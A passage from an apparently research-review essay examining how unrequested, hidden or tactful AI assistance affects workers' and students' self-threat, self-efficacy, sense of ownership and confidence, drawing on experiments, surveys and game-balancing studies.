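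However, the two scenarios differ in more than whether the AI asks permission. The worker who receives an offer still has to upload the data and wait, while the other worker already has a draft. Some readers may have resented PPointAI for acting without asking but liked having the work done, and these reactions could have cancelled out. A cleaner test would have the AI produce the same draft in both scenarios and, in only one of them, ask before showing it.

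### Does the threat make people refuse help?

Workers who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help, expected it to improve their performance less, and were less inclined to recommend that their company keep using the technology. Harari and Amir conclude that unrequested help puts people off partly because it threatens them. In the second experiment, offering help raised self-threat by 0.46 points, and each additional point of self-threat was associated with a 0.47-point drop in willingness. Multiplying the two gives about 0.22 points, a little under half of the total drop of 0.50 points.

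This calculation assumes that the threat caused the reluctance. The researchers randomly assigned which message people saw, but not how threatened they felt, and people rated their threat and reluctance in the same questionnaire. Someone who hates pop-ups could have rated the assistant poorly on every question. Self-threat also can't explain the whole pattern. ChatGPT's unsolicited offer was, if anything, slightly less threatening than Taylor's, yet people were clearly less willing to accept it. Perhaps they doubted that its ideas would be good.

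Answers to the question about future use are harder to compare between the two helpers, because workers who had read about ChatGPT said whether they would recommend ChatGPT, while those who had read about Taylor said whether they would recommend Microsoft Teams. A low score for ChatGPT may therefore reflect what people already thought of the two products.

### When the threat grows

Three earlier experiments by an overlapping group of researchers looked for conditions that make unasked AI help more threatening. In *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people scenarios in which the task either mattered to the person's identity or didn't. Unasked help raised self-threat more when the task mattered. For example, if Ruth thinks of herself as a good presenter but doesn't care about being good at filling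 in forms, she might be offended if an assistant stepped in on her client presentation but grateful if it took over her travel expenses.

*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) studied 199 software developers and varied how competent the AI was compared with the developer. Unrequested help was threatening when the AI was more competent than the developer, but not when it was equally or less competent.

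This finding implies that better assistants could threaten more people, since they outperform more users on more tasks. But the threat may not keep growing, because people may stop treating a skill as part of their identity once machines are plainly better at it. Few accountants, for example, now feel inadequate because a spreadsheet adds faster than they do.

Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, tested a more drastic kind of help. Their 92 participants imagined that they were coding a new feature and that it was taking longer than usual. In one version, they asked a fictional assistant called CoCreator to take over. In the other, CoCreator approached them and said, "I have noticed that you are taking more time than usual". In both versions, CoCreator would write all the code and send it to the team as final before the user could check it.

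The researchers measured the loss of competence-based self-esteem with three statements, one of which was that CoCreator "makes me feel that I do things poorly". The average was 3.45 out of 7 when the user had asked for help and 4.21 when CoCreator had taken the initiative (d ≈ 0.39). One of the statements is about confidence in having the skills to get work done, so this scale comes closer to measuring self-efficacy than Harari and Amir's does. But it measures how the assistant makes people feel about their work in general, not whether they think they could write this particular feature alone.

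The evidence for the difference is fairly weak. The difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, programming frequency and other characteristics, but the averages and spreads suggest that it would narrowly miss significance without those adjustments. CoCreator's message also combined an unasked offer with a remark about the user's slowness and a hint that it had been timing them, any of which could have hurt. A programmer might have accepted the offer cheerfully if the message had left out its first sentence.

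People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI reacted more strongly. The published regression implies that CoCreator's initiative lowered competence-based self-esteem by about 1.8 points in people whose self-rated knowledge was one standard deviation above average, and by almost nothing in people one standard deviation below. These estimates are rough, since the study had only 92 people, but the direction is surprising because one might expect people who understand AI to take a pop-up less personally. They may have had a clearer idea of how well the AI could code, or been more invested in being technically capable. One item on the knowledge scale was whether they were one of the "experts" on AI among their friends.

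### A competent AI in a team meeting

*The New Social Image*, by Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), reports a more complicated relation between an AI's competence and its initiative. Fifty people watched four videos of a team meeting in which an AI called TAI advised the team lead through a speaker on the table. In two videos TAI spoke only when the lead addressed it by name, and in the other two it often spoke without being asked. Its suggestions were either useful or rather poor. When the team discussed holidays, for example, the competent and talkative TAI proposed a shared digital calendar, while the less competent and quieter version suggested that everyone email the lead.

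Half of the participants, all of them supervisors or leaders in their own jobs, answered as if they were the team lead, and the ratings below are theirs. Autonomy here means only control over decisions and actions.

| TAI's behaviour | Self-efficacy (1 to 7) | Autonomy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions, on request | 4.55 | 3.76 |
| Poor suggestions, unasked | 3.87 | 3.73 |
| Good suggestions, on request | 5.79 | 3.71 |
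| Good suggestions, unasked | 4.21 | 2.44 |

Leads felt most capable when TAI gave good advice and otherwise kept quiet, and much less capable when it gave good advice unasked, so the AI's competence alone did not lower self-efficacy. Autonomy hardly varied across the first three videos but fell by more than a point in the last. A talkative TAI with poor ideas may have left the lead in charge because the lead still had to overrule it.

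The other 25 participants, who reported to a supervisor in real life, judged the lead from a team member's point of view. They also rated the lead's self-efficacy lower when the competent TAI interrupted (4.59) than when it waited (5.61), and they saw the lead as less accountable for the work. Workers who fear that an AI's help will lower their status may therefore be right about how it looks to others.

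The participants were again rating an imagined situation. The talkative TAI also interrupted a meeting in front of the lead's staff, which would be irritating from anyone. The same suggestions in a private message might have done less damage.

### Why would a program's help threaten anyone?

The simplest explanation is that people take the help as a sign that they aren't capable, as Bolger and Amarel found for advice between students. This fits the higher ratings for unasked help, and it could explain why the increase was smaller for ChatGPT than for Taylor, whose opinion matters to a worker's reputation. But Harari and Amir did not vary the implied judgment separately from the offer. They suggest affirming people's competence before helping them, much as Bolger and Amarel's helper did, but leave open whether this would work for an AI.

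The explanation has to be different for requested help, because the worker has already decided to ask. Harari and Amir think people are comfortable asking a colleague because they can return the favour, and that they lack this reassurance with an AI. However, they didn't measure whether anyone thought about returning favours, and people could also find it easier to ask an AI because they would owe it nothing.

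Some of the extra threat may instead come from worry about what colleagues will think. One of the five statements was about losing status for using the helper's ideas. A worker could agree with it about ChatGPT because colleagues look down on AI use, without feeling any less capable. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) suggests that when workers turn to colleagues after using AI, admitting to it may add to the usual embarrassment of needing help, and they may fear hearing that an AI could have answered their question. Separate results for the five statements would show how much of the difference between ChatGPT and Taylor comes from the one about status.

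In a tutoring experiment by Vu and colleagues, students felt no less competent when their tutor was presented as an AI. The 27 computer science students worked over text chat with two tutors, one supposedly human and the other supposedly an AI. The same human researcher played both, so only the label differed. After each session, the students rated how competent they had felt, and the median was 10 out of 12 for both tutors. Five students said they felt more pressure or anxiety with the human, and one explained that an AI "wouldn't judge" their mistakes.

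The two results are compatible. Students expect a tutor to know more than they do, while an office worker who asks for help with a presentation may feel that they ought to have managed alone. The tutoring study was also small, and some students suspected that the human tutor was an AI, which would have made the two conditions more alike. But it involved real problems and real mistakes, and it gives a reason to doubt that people generally find help from an AI more threatening than help from a person.

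People may also feel threatened because they compare themselves with a better performer. Bolger and Amarel found no evidence of this among students who received advice on a speech, but the helper was just another student. Adam and colleagues found that only a superior AI threatened developers, which seems to support this explanation. However, people also give more weight to the judgment of a competent helper. If a chess grandmaster offers to take over Ruth's game, she may feel bad because the grandmaster plays better or because someone who knows chess thinks she is losing. Adam and colleagues varied the AI's competence, and greater competence would strengthen both reactions, so their result does not favour either explanation.

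The quiet and competent TAI made team leads feel more capable, so comparison alone is not enough to make people feel less capable. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, which concerns journalism and communication students, makes the general point that people do not always think less of themselves after comparing themselves with someone better, but tend to when they dwell on their disadvantage. An AI that interrupts with the right answer may draw attention to that disadvantage, whereas good advice on request can feel like a resource.

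Software designers usually attribute the threat to a loss of control. That explanation fits the fall in autonomy when the competent TAI kept speaking up. It fits Harari and Amir's second experiment less well, because workers who could still refuse help felt just as threatened as those who found a draft waiting. The pop-up may already have taken away some control, though, by determining when workers thought about help. In the CoCreator experiment, users gave up all control over the code in both versions, so loss of control can't explain the difference between the versions, although it may have raised both scores.

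### How much can imagined help tell us?

The scenarios gave hundreds of people exactly the same message, which is difficult with a real chatbot. Most people who read about ChatGPT's unasked offer probably did not feel threatened by it. Their average threat score of 2.70 is well below the scale's midpoint of 4, though the wide spread of answers suggests that a minority agreed with the statements. Average willingness to accept the help was above the midpoint in every scenario. The CoCreator scores were closer to the middle of their scale, but that assistant had called users slow and planned to send out work they could not check.

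Real help might threaten people more or less than help described in a scenario. Someone reading a scenario has no client, no deadline and no half-finished slides to feel protective about, which should weaken the reaction. But the scenario contains little besides the offer, and participants then answer a direct question about whether the helper challenges their ability, which may strengthen it. At work, Ruth might close the pop-up in a second without wondering what it implied about her.

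The participants also never saw the help. In most of the scenarios it hadn't arrived yet, and even those who imagined receiving a draft presentation couldn't read it. Ruth might feel relieved or outclassed if the draft were excellent, and more confident if it were terrible.

Harari and Amir also point out that they measured only intentions, so they cannot say whether self-threat reduces the actual use of AI. They leave open whether the feeling fades as people learn what to expect from an assistant, which a single reading can't show. Ruth may take the first unrequested offer of help as a comment on her ability, but by the fiftieth she will probably have noticed that the assistant makes these offers to everyone, or found out how to turn them off.

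### People using a working assistant

Recent studies with real software found that unrequested help often irritated people, though they sometimes preferred it. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with an AI support agent that commented on their moves. Four complained about its interruptions. One disliked that it "was telling me the answer before I asked it", and another disliked getting feedback on changes they had not finished making. They rarely objected to the content, and several liked the same kind of explanation when they had sought it.

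These complaints resemble self-threat because both involve unrequested help, but none of the quoted players said the agent made them feel incompetent. They sound more like people annoyed by repeated interruptions. The difference matters for design because better timing might reduce the annoyance without changing what the help implies about the user.

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that people disliked automatic help with a puzzle. Its 66 participants slid cars around a grid to clear an exit for a red one. One group could press a button to have the AI make some moves, a second group got the moves automatically after a pause, and a third had no AI. Each puzzle started with a budget of three dollars, which shrank by one cent every second and five cents for every AI move.

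People with automatic help rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 among those with the button. The difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how often people had used the help or how far they had got. The two groups made similar progress, so better results don't explain the higher ratings. One participant said the automatic help felt like "a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely", and some people with the button wished the AI would notice when they were stuck.

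But participants had in effect requested this help in advance, because before each puzzle they chose how long the pause should be and how many moves the AI would make. Harari and Amir similarly suggest letting users set how much initiative an assistant may take. Also, few people base their identity on how well they slide toy cars, and the questionnaire didn't measure self-threat. The study therefore shows that people can like help that starts by itself, at least under these mild conditions.

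Preferences also depended on how people worked. Of the 12 participants without an AI who planned their moves systematically, 10 said they would rather request help. Among the 9 who relied on trial and error, 5 would have liked help to appear after failed attempts. One person worried that hints would "take away the satisfaction of solving", which would make people feel less competent even if they didn't feel judged.

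*Should AI Ask First?* (2026) compared an AI mentor that asked the first question with one that waited, in a learning experiment with 81 people. While studying a 14-minute video on Bayes' theorem, learners exchanged an average of 10.5 messages with the first mentor and 2.9 with the second. They evidently did not avoid the mentor that asked first, but the message count is a poor measure of how they felt about it, because a mentor that keeps starting conversations will get more messages even from people who reply out of politeness.

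The best evidence on repeated use comes from *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a five-day study of 15 professional programmers doing their normal work. An assistant in their code editor offered suggestions at three kinds of moment, including just after they committed a change (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history) and just after they rejected an edit by the AI. Programmers opened 52% of the offers that followed a commit. After rejecting an edit, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%, and one programmer compared these offers to an advertisement.

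Timing and usefulness probably mattered more here than self-threat. Self-threat could explain part of the programmers' reaction, since an offer to improve code they have just rejected implies that they were wrong to reject it. But that code was the AI's. An offer to review their own finished code seems a more obvious threat to their competence, yet they welcomed it more. Only 27% of them considered the suggestions reliable, which is reason enough to dismiss many of them.

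The response rates stayed much the same from day to day, with no sign that the programmers came to like the offers more or grew tired of them. But the number of active users fell from 18 to 8 over the five days, and those who disliked the assistant most may have left first. All the participants also already used AI tools at least weekly. To find out whether self-threat fades, a study of this kind would need to ask about it each day and include people who stopped using the assistant.

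*Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) measured confidence on two writing occasions, and people with AI help reported more confidence than people without it. But the pilot had 13 participants, and only 2 of them wrote without AI. The estimated effect of full AI help on self-efficacy ranged from a moderate loss to a very large gain, so the study can't rule out harm.

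Unrequested help can nevertheless imply, in a real conversation, that the person receiving it is incapable. In the tutoring experiment by Vu and colleagues, three students found it demotivating when a tutor offered to give them the answer. Two of them were talking about the supposed AI. One student said the offer "made me feel like I wasn't close at all" and like they should give up. The tutor made these offers because the session had run past its planned 30 minutes.

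## Should an AI make its help less noticeable?

If an offer of help can make a student want to give up, an obvious remedy is to help people without their noticing. Some game designers already do this. When players of unequal ability compete, the weaker one keeps losing and the stronger one gets bored, so some games favour whoever is behind. In *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play*, Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues (2011) argued that the usual methods can be too noticeable and proposed subtler ones for aiming games, such as a cursor that covers a larger area.

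The human studies suggest that an assistant could avoid much of the harm by helping openly, without hinting that the user is incapable. Hidden help raised self-esteem in one experiment, but when help is hidden, people can't tell what they did themselves, check what the assistant did, or notice that it has influenced them.

### A dance game with hidden help

*Effects of balancing for physical abilities on player performance, experience and self-esteem* (Gerling, Miller and colleagues, 2014) is the closest test with a machine. It compared three ways of evening out a contest between pairs of players in a dance game. Arrows fall down the screen, and each player must step on the matching part of a mat when an arrow reaches the target zone. Smeddinck, one of the researchers, later summarised the results in *Human-Computer Interaction with Adaptable & Adaptive Motion-based Games for Health* (2020).

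| Method | What the game changed | Effect on the contest | Effect on the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different steps (easy to see) | Each player got their own sequence of arrows | Evened out the number of successful steps best | Weaker players had lower self-esteem and thought less of their own performance; stronger players felt less connected to their partner |
| More generous timing (hidden) | A step could be further off the beat and still count as good | Produced the closest scores, but weaker players won no more often | Both players had higher self-esteem |
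| Score multiplier (hidden) | The same steps earned different numbers of points | Weaker players won more often and outscored the stronger ones | Weaker players had higher self-esteem |

The three methods differed in more than visibility, so the apparent advantage of hiding help in these results may have other causes. A player who sees easy arrows on her side of the screen and hard ones on her friend's learns how the game rates them both. The hidden methods also gave weaker players better results for the same dancing, and people may feel better about themselves after a good score whether or not they know they were helped. A fair test of concealment would give everyone the same generous timing and tell only half of them about it.

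Who lost self-esteem is also less certain than the table suggests. Smeddinck names the weaker players, but in the summary published with their paper, Gerling and colleagues mention only a reduction "in dyads", meaning pairs.

In a second study, the researchers combined the two hidden methods for pairs in which one player used a wheelchair. Players in wheelchairs enjoyed the game and liked that their chair was part of it. They still often lost, so the help was probably too weak, but they said they didn't mind. Some of their opponents felt uncomfortable about beating a person with a disability. The study shows that a game with hidden help can be enjoyable, but it had no openly balanced version for comparison, so it doesn't show whether hiding the help contributed to the enjoyment.

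A rival was watching in both studies. Smeddinck contrasts the result with single-player games, where people accepted visible adjustments surprisingly well. Ruth, alone at her desk, is more like the single player as long as nobody is watching her work.

### Telling players about the same help

*How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* (Sako, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the fair test. Nine people, four of whom had a disability affecting their arms or hands, played one-on-one matches of a shooting game. The researchers varied whether the game helped players aim and, separately, whether the players knew about the help.

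The help roughly halved the average gap in scores, from 556 points to between 282 and 344. Telling players about the help made no notable difference to the results, to their enjoyment or to how fair they considered the match. Seven of the nine thought players should be told. All four players with disabilities said they had no need to hide their assistance, and the novices among the others wanted to know because it would make losing easier to accept. Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of disclosure in either direction, but these players did experience both versions.

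*Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games* (Gordon, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of help in competitive games and found that telling players about the help did not reduce their enjoyment. In several studies, players who knew about the help felt more competent. However, *The Trick is to Stay Behind?* (Gonçalves, Barros and colleagues, 2024) cites both work in which disclosure made games seem fairer and studies in which knowing about the help reduced weaker players' motivation and sense of achievement.

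Players may also work out what a game is doing without being told. *How Game Balancing Affects Play* followed eight young people with cerebral palsy for six days as they played two games that compensated for differences in pedalling and aiming. The players found the games more motivating and fairer with this help than without it, even after they had time to understand it. If the benefit had depended on their not understanding the help, it should have faded over the six days.

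### Tact without concealment

Tactful help avoids suggesting that people couldn't have managed alone but, unlike concealed help, lets them know they were helped. The two are easy to confuse because both can spare someone's feelings, and because much of what psychologists counted as invisible support was really tact, such as talking to a partner as an equal.

In the speech experiments described earlier, direct advice caused no extra distress when the helper said the speaker didn't need it. This suggests that tactful wording may be enough to avoid the added distress, at least between people. If the same is true of an AI, it should try rewording its help before hiding it, because rewording would remove the insult and keep the user fully informed.

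Suppose the assistant detects that two totals in Ruth's presentation don't match. If it silently corrected one, Ruth would feel fine but wouldn't learn that her spreadsheet contains an error. If it offered to help because she seemed to be struggling with the figures, she would know about the problem but probably resent the remark. It could instead display, "The totals on slides 4 and 7 differ by 300. Slide 7 may leave out March." This message is just as noticeable as the offer of help, but it comments on the slides rather than on Ruth.

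An assistant shouldn't simply copy the helper's reassuring sentence, either. It may have no grounds for telling Ruth that she doesn't need help, and if it tells everyone the same thing, she will soon stop believing it. It can avoid both insulting and flattering her by not commenting on whether she needs help.

### What people lose when help is hidden

Hidden help can protect people's confidence by misinforming them about their ability. A dancer who doesn't know that her score is being multiplied will reasonably conclude that she has improved. *Assistance in Games*, a student dissertation (Lusty, 2026), compared three versions of a platform game and reported that invisible assistance raised players' opinion of their own skill. If the players jumped no better than before, that higher opinion was wrong.

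Users can misjudge what they could do alone even when an assistant's help is visible, and hiding the help removes one of the clues they need to correct themselves. The mistake hardly matters in a game, but at work, an employee who overestimates what she can do alone might volunteer to present next month's figures from a client's office where she can't use the assistant.

People also can't correct a change they don't know about. If the assistant polishes Ruth's prose and turns "sales may fall" into "sales will fall", the new sentence is more confident and possibly false. She would catch this if the assistant marked the change. Otherwise, she may not find out until her client asks why she is so certain.

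Ruth's opinions could change as well. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which biased AI models influenced both what people wrote and what they believed. Visible suggestions can also persuade people, so openness only partly protects her autonomy. But if Ruth knows which sentences came from the assistant, she can go back and ask herself whether she agrees with them.

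### Whose text is it?

Most research on hidden and visible contributions from AI assistants is about writing. It often measures psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is "mine". Ownership is related to autonomy but differs from it, because people can feel that a text is theirs even when someone else supplied the argument.

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people to write an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. Writers had to press a button to get a suggestion, which was never longer than a sentence. It appeared in grey and turned black like the rest of the text if they accepted it.

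On a seven-point scale, writers' sense of ownership was about 1.0 points lower for the proposal than for the email and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Writers also found the work easier with AI. But everyone wrote the email alone and the other two texts with AI, so the type of text could also have affected ownership. People may feel less attached to a business proposal than to an email, in which case the AI caused only part of the drop.

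Half of the writers got suggestions that matched a sample of their earlier writing. Their sense of ownership was about 0.43 points higher than that of writers who got ordinary suggestions, even though the share of AI text in their drafts was about five percentage points higher.

This is roughly what one would expect from making help less noticeable, although the writers still saw every suggestion before accepting it. They weren't necessarily fooled. A suggested sentence that sounds like Ruth may say what she would have said anyway, and then she can fairly call it hers. But it could equally contain an argument she has never considered. The ownership ratings can't distinguish these cases, though asking writers to defend particular sentences a week later might.

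*Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) describes an experiment in which Hoque and colleagues built a writing system that tracked where each piece of text came from. Writers who had this information felt more in control and more like owners of the text, because it made them think about what the AI had added. If people felt less ownership because they could see the AI's contribution, showing it more clearly should have had the opposite effect.

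Many commercial products have gone the other way. Carrera and colleagues examined 12 AI writing programs in May 2024 and found what they call magic-like features in nine of them. These features had icons of wands and sparkles, produced text with one click, and gave the writer few ways to control the result. Users know that an AI wrote the text, but they can't see how the program arrived at it or where they could step in.

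People can also know that AI did much of the work and still feel that the work is theirs. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the first task without AI, compared with 63% for the second. Some had wanted to make children's books or graphic novels for years but couldn't draw, and were proud of the books that AI illustrated under their direction.

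People disowned work when they had only approved it or couldn't understand it. One respondent wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Another didn't understand much of the code an AI had written and expected to be annoyed at having to fix it. Concealing the AI's part would still have left both of them without control, though they might not have noticed.

The survey was informal, with 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users whom the researchers reached through their own networks. It is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

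Respondents also differed in what they wanted others to know. Some wanted to credit the AI accurately to avoid taking credit they didn't deserve. Others feared that a simple "made with AI" label would hide their own work, and preferred to explain what they and the AI had each done. A record of who contributed what would help both groups, and it could be private. Ruth may want to know which slides the assistant changed without wanting her client to know. Software can show her the changes and let her decide whether to tell anyone.

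### Spelling, accessibility and defaults

A rule that all help must be conspicuous would make software tiresome to use. Ruth does not want a message each time her software corrects "recieve" to "receive". Forty such messages in an evening would interrupt her and keep reminding her that she can't spell, which could harm her confidence more than the corrections themselves.

The case for less noticeable help is even stronger with accessibility aids. A program that steadies the cursor for someone with a tremor is most useful when that person can forget about it and get on with their work. The aid is unobtrusive but not hidden from its user, who normally switched it on, knows what it does and can switch it off. The same is true of spelling correction if the program underlines or lists its changes.

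Knowing about a feature in general isn't always enough, however. Ruth may have agreed to let the assistant "improve" her text and still object when it changes "may" to "will", because that changes a claim she will have to answer for. Correcting "recieve" is different because she would want the same spelling, a mistake would do little damage, and nothing she believes about the client depends on it.

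People differ in which parts of their writing they want to control. Reza and colleagues interviewed 15 writers and found that those who cared most about content, such as academics, wanted to own the planning, while creative writers wanted control over the wording and revision. An economist might happily let an assistant smooth her sentences, but a novelist who spells a character's speech the way it sounds could find even a spelling correction intrusive. Quiet correction also deprives a child who is learning to spell of practice.

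Defaults are harder to judge, since software can't avoid having them. When Ruth inserts a chart, its vertical axis has to start somewhere. A 2% fall in sales looks like a small dip if the axis starts at zero, but like a collapse if it starts just below the lowest figure. The software doesn't need to mention its default font, but a default that changes what the client will conclude should have a visible setting, even if most people leave it alone.

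An assistant can interrupt people less without hiding anything important if it lets them decide in advance which changes they want to see. In a study with eight pairs of players, Gonçalves and colleagues found that taking decisions about the help away from players could spoil the game for them. Ruth might tell the assistant once that it may fix spelling and align text boxes without asking, but must show her every change to a number, a claim or a recommendation.

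## Does using AI lower people's confidence or inflate it?

Under Bandura's theory, a successful presentation could lower or raise Ruth's self-efficacy, depending on whether she credits the assistant or herself. In studies that asked people about their confidence after using AI, some doubted they could do the work alone, while others became more confident in their answers even though the AI had given them wrong ones.

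These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about confidence in different things. In the most direct experiment, people who pasted in an AI's text became less confident that they could work without AI. Most of the evidence for higher confidence concerns work people did with AI, and doesn't show whether they thought they could have done it alone.

### Copying an AI's text

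Lee, Yin and Jia gave about 270 professionals two short writing tasks like those they did at work. For the first task, one group wrote without AI, a second wrote a draft and refined it with AI, and a third pasted in text the AI had produced. Everyone then did the second task without AI. After each task, participants rated their self-efficacy, defined here as confidence in completing the task without AI.

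According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, self-efficacy was nearly 10% lower among people who had pasted in AI-generated text than among those who had written their own. People who had used AI to refine their own drafts were about as confident as those who had worked without it.

Both groups that used AI knew it was helping them, but only the group that left it the whole task lost confidence, so noticing the help was not enough to cause the loss. However, the researchers told people to paste in the text, and someone told to contribute nothing may feel more dispensable than Ruth does when she hands over her slides to save an evening.

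The loss of confidence was still there after the second task. This is a little surprising, since Bandura would expect people to regain some confidence by writing a text themselves. But the comparison group had written two texts by then. The people who had pasted may also have been comparing their own writing with the AI's. They were more satisfied than the comparison group with their first text, but 21% less satisfied with their second. The whole experiment took under half an hour, so nobody knows whether the loss of confidence lasted until the next day.

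People can also lose interest in a task without losing confidence in their ability to do it. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments in which Wu, Liu and colleagues gave 3,500 people tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Those who used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second without it reported an 11% decline in intrinsic motivation and a 20% increase in boredom. The researchers think people felt disconnected from the work because they didn't fully control the result. A simpler possible explanation is that writing an email feels slow after watching ChatGPT write one in seconds. People could lose interest for either reason without doubting that they can write emails.

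Survey findings are similar but harder to interpret. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) covers a survey of 1,923 adults in Canada and the United States, in which about six in ten said that AI "did most of the thinking". Participants also reported less confidence in their independent reasoning. Asianet Newsable adds that people who questioned, adjusted or rejected the AI's suggestions felt more confident. Challenging an AI may preserve confidence, as refining one's own draft seemed to do in the experiment, but people who already trust their own reasoning are also more likely to overrule an AI.

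Another survey, *GenAI-supported co-creation among humanities undergraduates*, found no meaningful link between students' dependence on AI and their confidence about future tasks. But the analysis adjusted for students' self-efficacy and sense of agency. If dependence reduces confidence by weakening either of these, the adjustment could have hidden that effect.

### Students who found their work empty

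In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 software engineering students at a Canadian university. The students spent a semester designing and building a web application in teams of four or five, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed them during the course and held focus groups with eight teams at the end.

Some students ended up with programs they did not understand and had to ask the AI to fix them. One felt ashamed of relying on it "rather than my own knowledge". The same student had asked for code and received it as if by magic, but missed the feeling that "I am able to create this thing". That feeling is close to what Bandura meant by learning from one's own successes. Another student said the work "just felt kind of empty".

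This is good evidence that some students felt bad about depending on AI, but it doesn't show that their self-efficacy fell, because the researchers measured it only at the start. At that point, nearly all the students were confident in their programming, although 20 of the 43 had no web development experience. A hard project with tight deadlines might have lowered that confidence even without AI. Some students also thought the project was pointless.

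Some students seem to have doubted themselves before they came to depend on AI. One said that nobody on the team felt they knew more than the AI, "so it was like, why would we not just trust it?" Low confidence can therefore be a cause of heavy AI use as well as a result, and each could make the other worse. Gaining confidence could also reduce AI use, as with another student who used it less in the second half of the course because they felt "slightly more confident" with the basics of the programming language.

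Almost none of this appeared in the students' ratings. After each half of the project, nearly all of them agreed that AI had saved time or helped them reach their goals. The only sign of a problem was that 15 students after the first half, and 14 after the second, disagreed that it had helped them learn software architecture.

### Students who felt more capable with AI

The small writing pilot mentioned earlier, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Students in the pilot each wrote two argumentative essays, with different kinds of help from ChatGPT.

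| Help from ChatGPT | Students | Average self-efficacy (0 to 100) | Change from first to second essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and text | 4 | 82.2 | +0.5 |
| Ideas only | 2 | 80.1 | +11.1 |
| Text only | 5 | 76.6 | −5.7 |
| None | 2 | 61.8 | +1.3 |

With groups this small, every confidence interval included zero, so the ranking could be due to chance. The low average without AI came mainly from one student who was used to writing with it. Judging from the average and standard deviation, that student scored about 45, while the other scored about 79, close to the students who had help. The 20-point gap between full help and none may therefore be due to one student having to write without a familiar tool.

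All five students who had help only with the text became less confident. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT not to praise or judge anyone, so harsh comments can't explain the drop. They suggest that the students, most of whom had submitted complete drafts for revision, compared their own sentences with the AI's better ones. If so, a rewritten draft can discourage someone without criticizing them. But there were only five students, and they could also have been tired by the second essay.

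The questionnaire asked students what they had been able to do in their just-finished essay, such as use evidence effectively to support their claims. A student could truthfully agree that they had done this even if ChatGPT had found the evidence and written the paragraph. The researchers suspect that full help builds confidence in writing with AI rather than in writing independently.

A larger survey has a similar limitation. *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (Shao, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) asked 206 engineering students how AI chatbots affected their psychological needs. The largest benefit students reported was relief from competence frustration, the feeling of being ineffective or a failure. The benefits were smaller for autonomy and smallest for relatedness.

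This relief is valuable, but students can feel less like failures without believing they could solve the next problem alone. The researchers also recruited them in the last three weeks of a ten-week term, when a chatbot that can explain a circuit late at night may be especially welcome. And the survey relied on students' own judgments of how AI had affected them, so it can't show how they would have felt without it.

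Longer courses provide better evidence that AI can raise self-efficacy. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, cites an eight-week programme in which Chinese university students practised a language with Duolingo and related AI tools. Their self-efficacy and motivation increased, and they became less anxious. This result is consistent with the experiment with pasted text, because learners who answer exercises for eight weeks have many successes of their own.

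### Confidence in wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the most striking evidence of inflated confidence. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI.

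The researchers designed the advice to be wrong by choosing details that people rarely write about online and an AI model that almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, participants queried this model live. In the others, they saw wrong answers it had given earlier.

In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3%. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. The researchers had made sure the advice was bad, so this drop doesn't show how AI affects accuracy in general. Three stronger models they tested often answered the other questions correctly, but all failed on the hardest one.

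In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated their confidence in their answers at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. People with AI rated theirs at 76 and got 10% right. The confidence scale was not a probability scale, so the close match without AI may be partly luck, but confidence far exceeded accuracy with AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know it was unreliable. Someone who has had many good answers from chatbots has some reason to trust one about a film, and their high rating may simply express that trust. Participants were asked about the answer they had given, not whether they now thought they knew more about films.

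Even if the result reflects trust in the AI, it isn't harmless. Since accuracy fell by two thirds, some people must have given up answers they would have got right. They were also capable of more care, since they consulted the AI less when they earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question, AI users went from declining 2% of questions to declining 8%, while people who faced the same stakes without AI declined 41%.

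The advice swayed people even when they had not asked for it. When it appeared automatically and no money was at stake, they declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. Unrequested help seems to have made people too willing to answer here, whereas in the imagined office scenarios it made them feel threatened.

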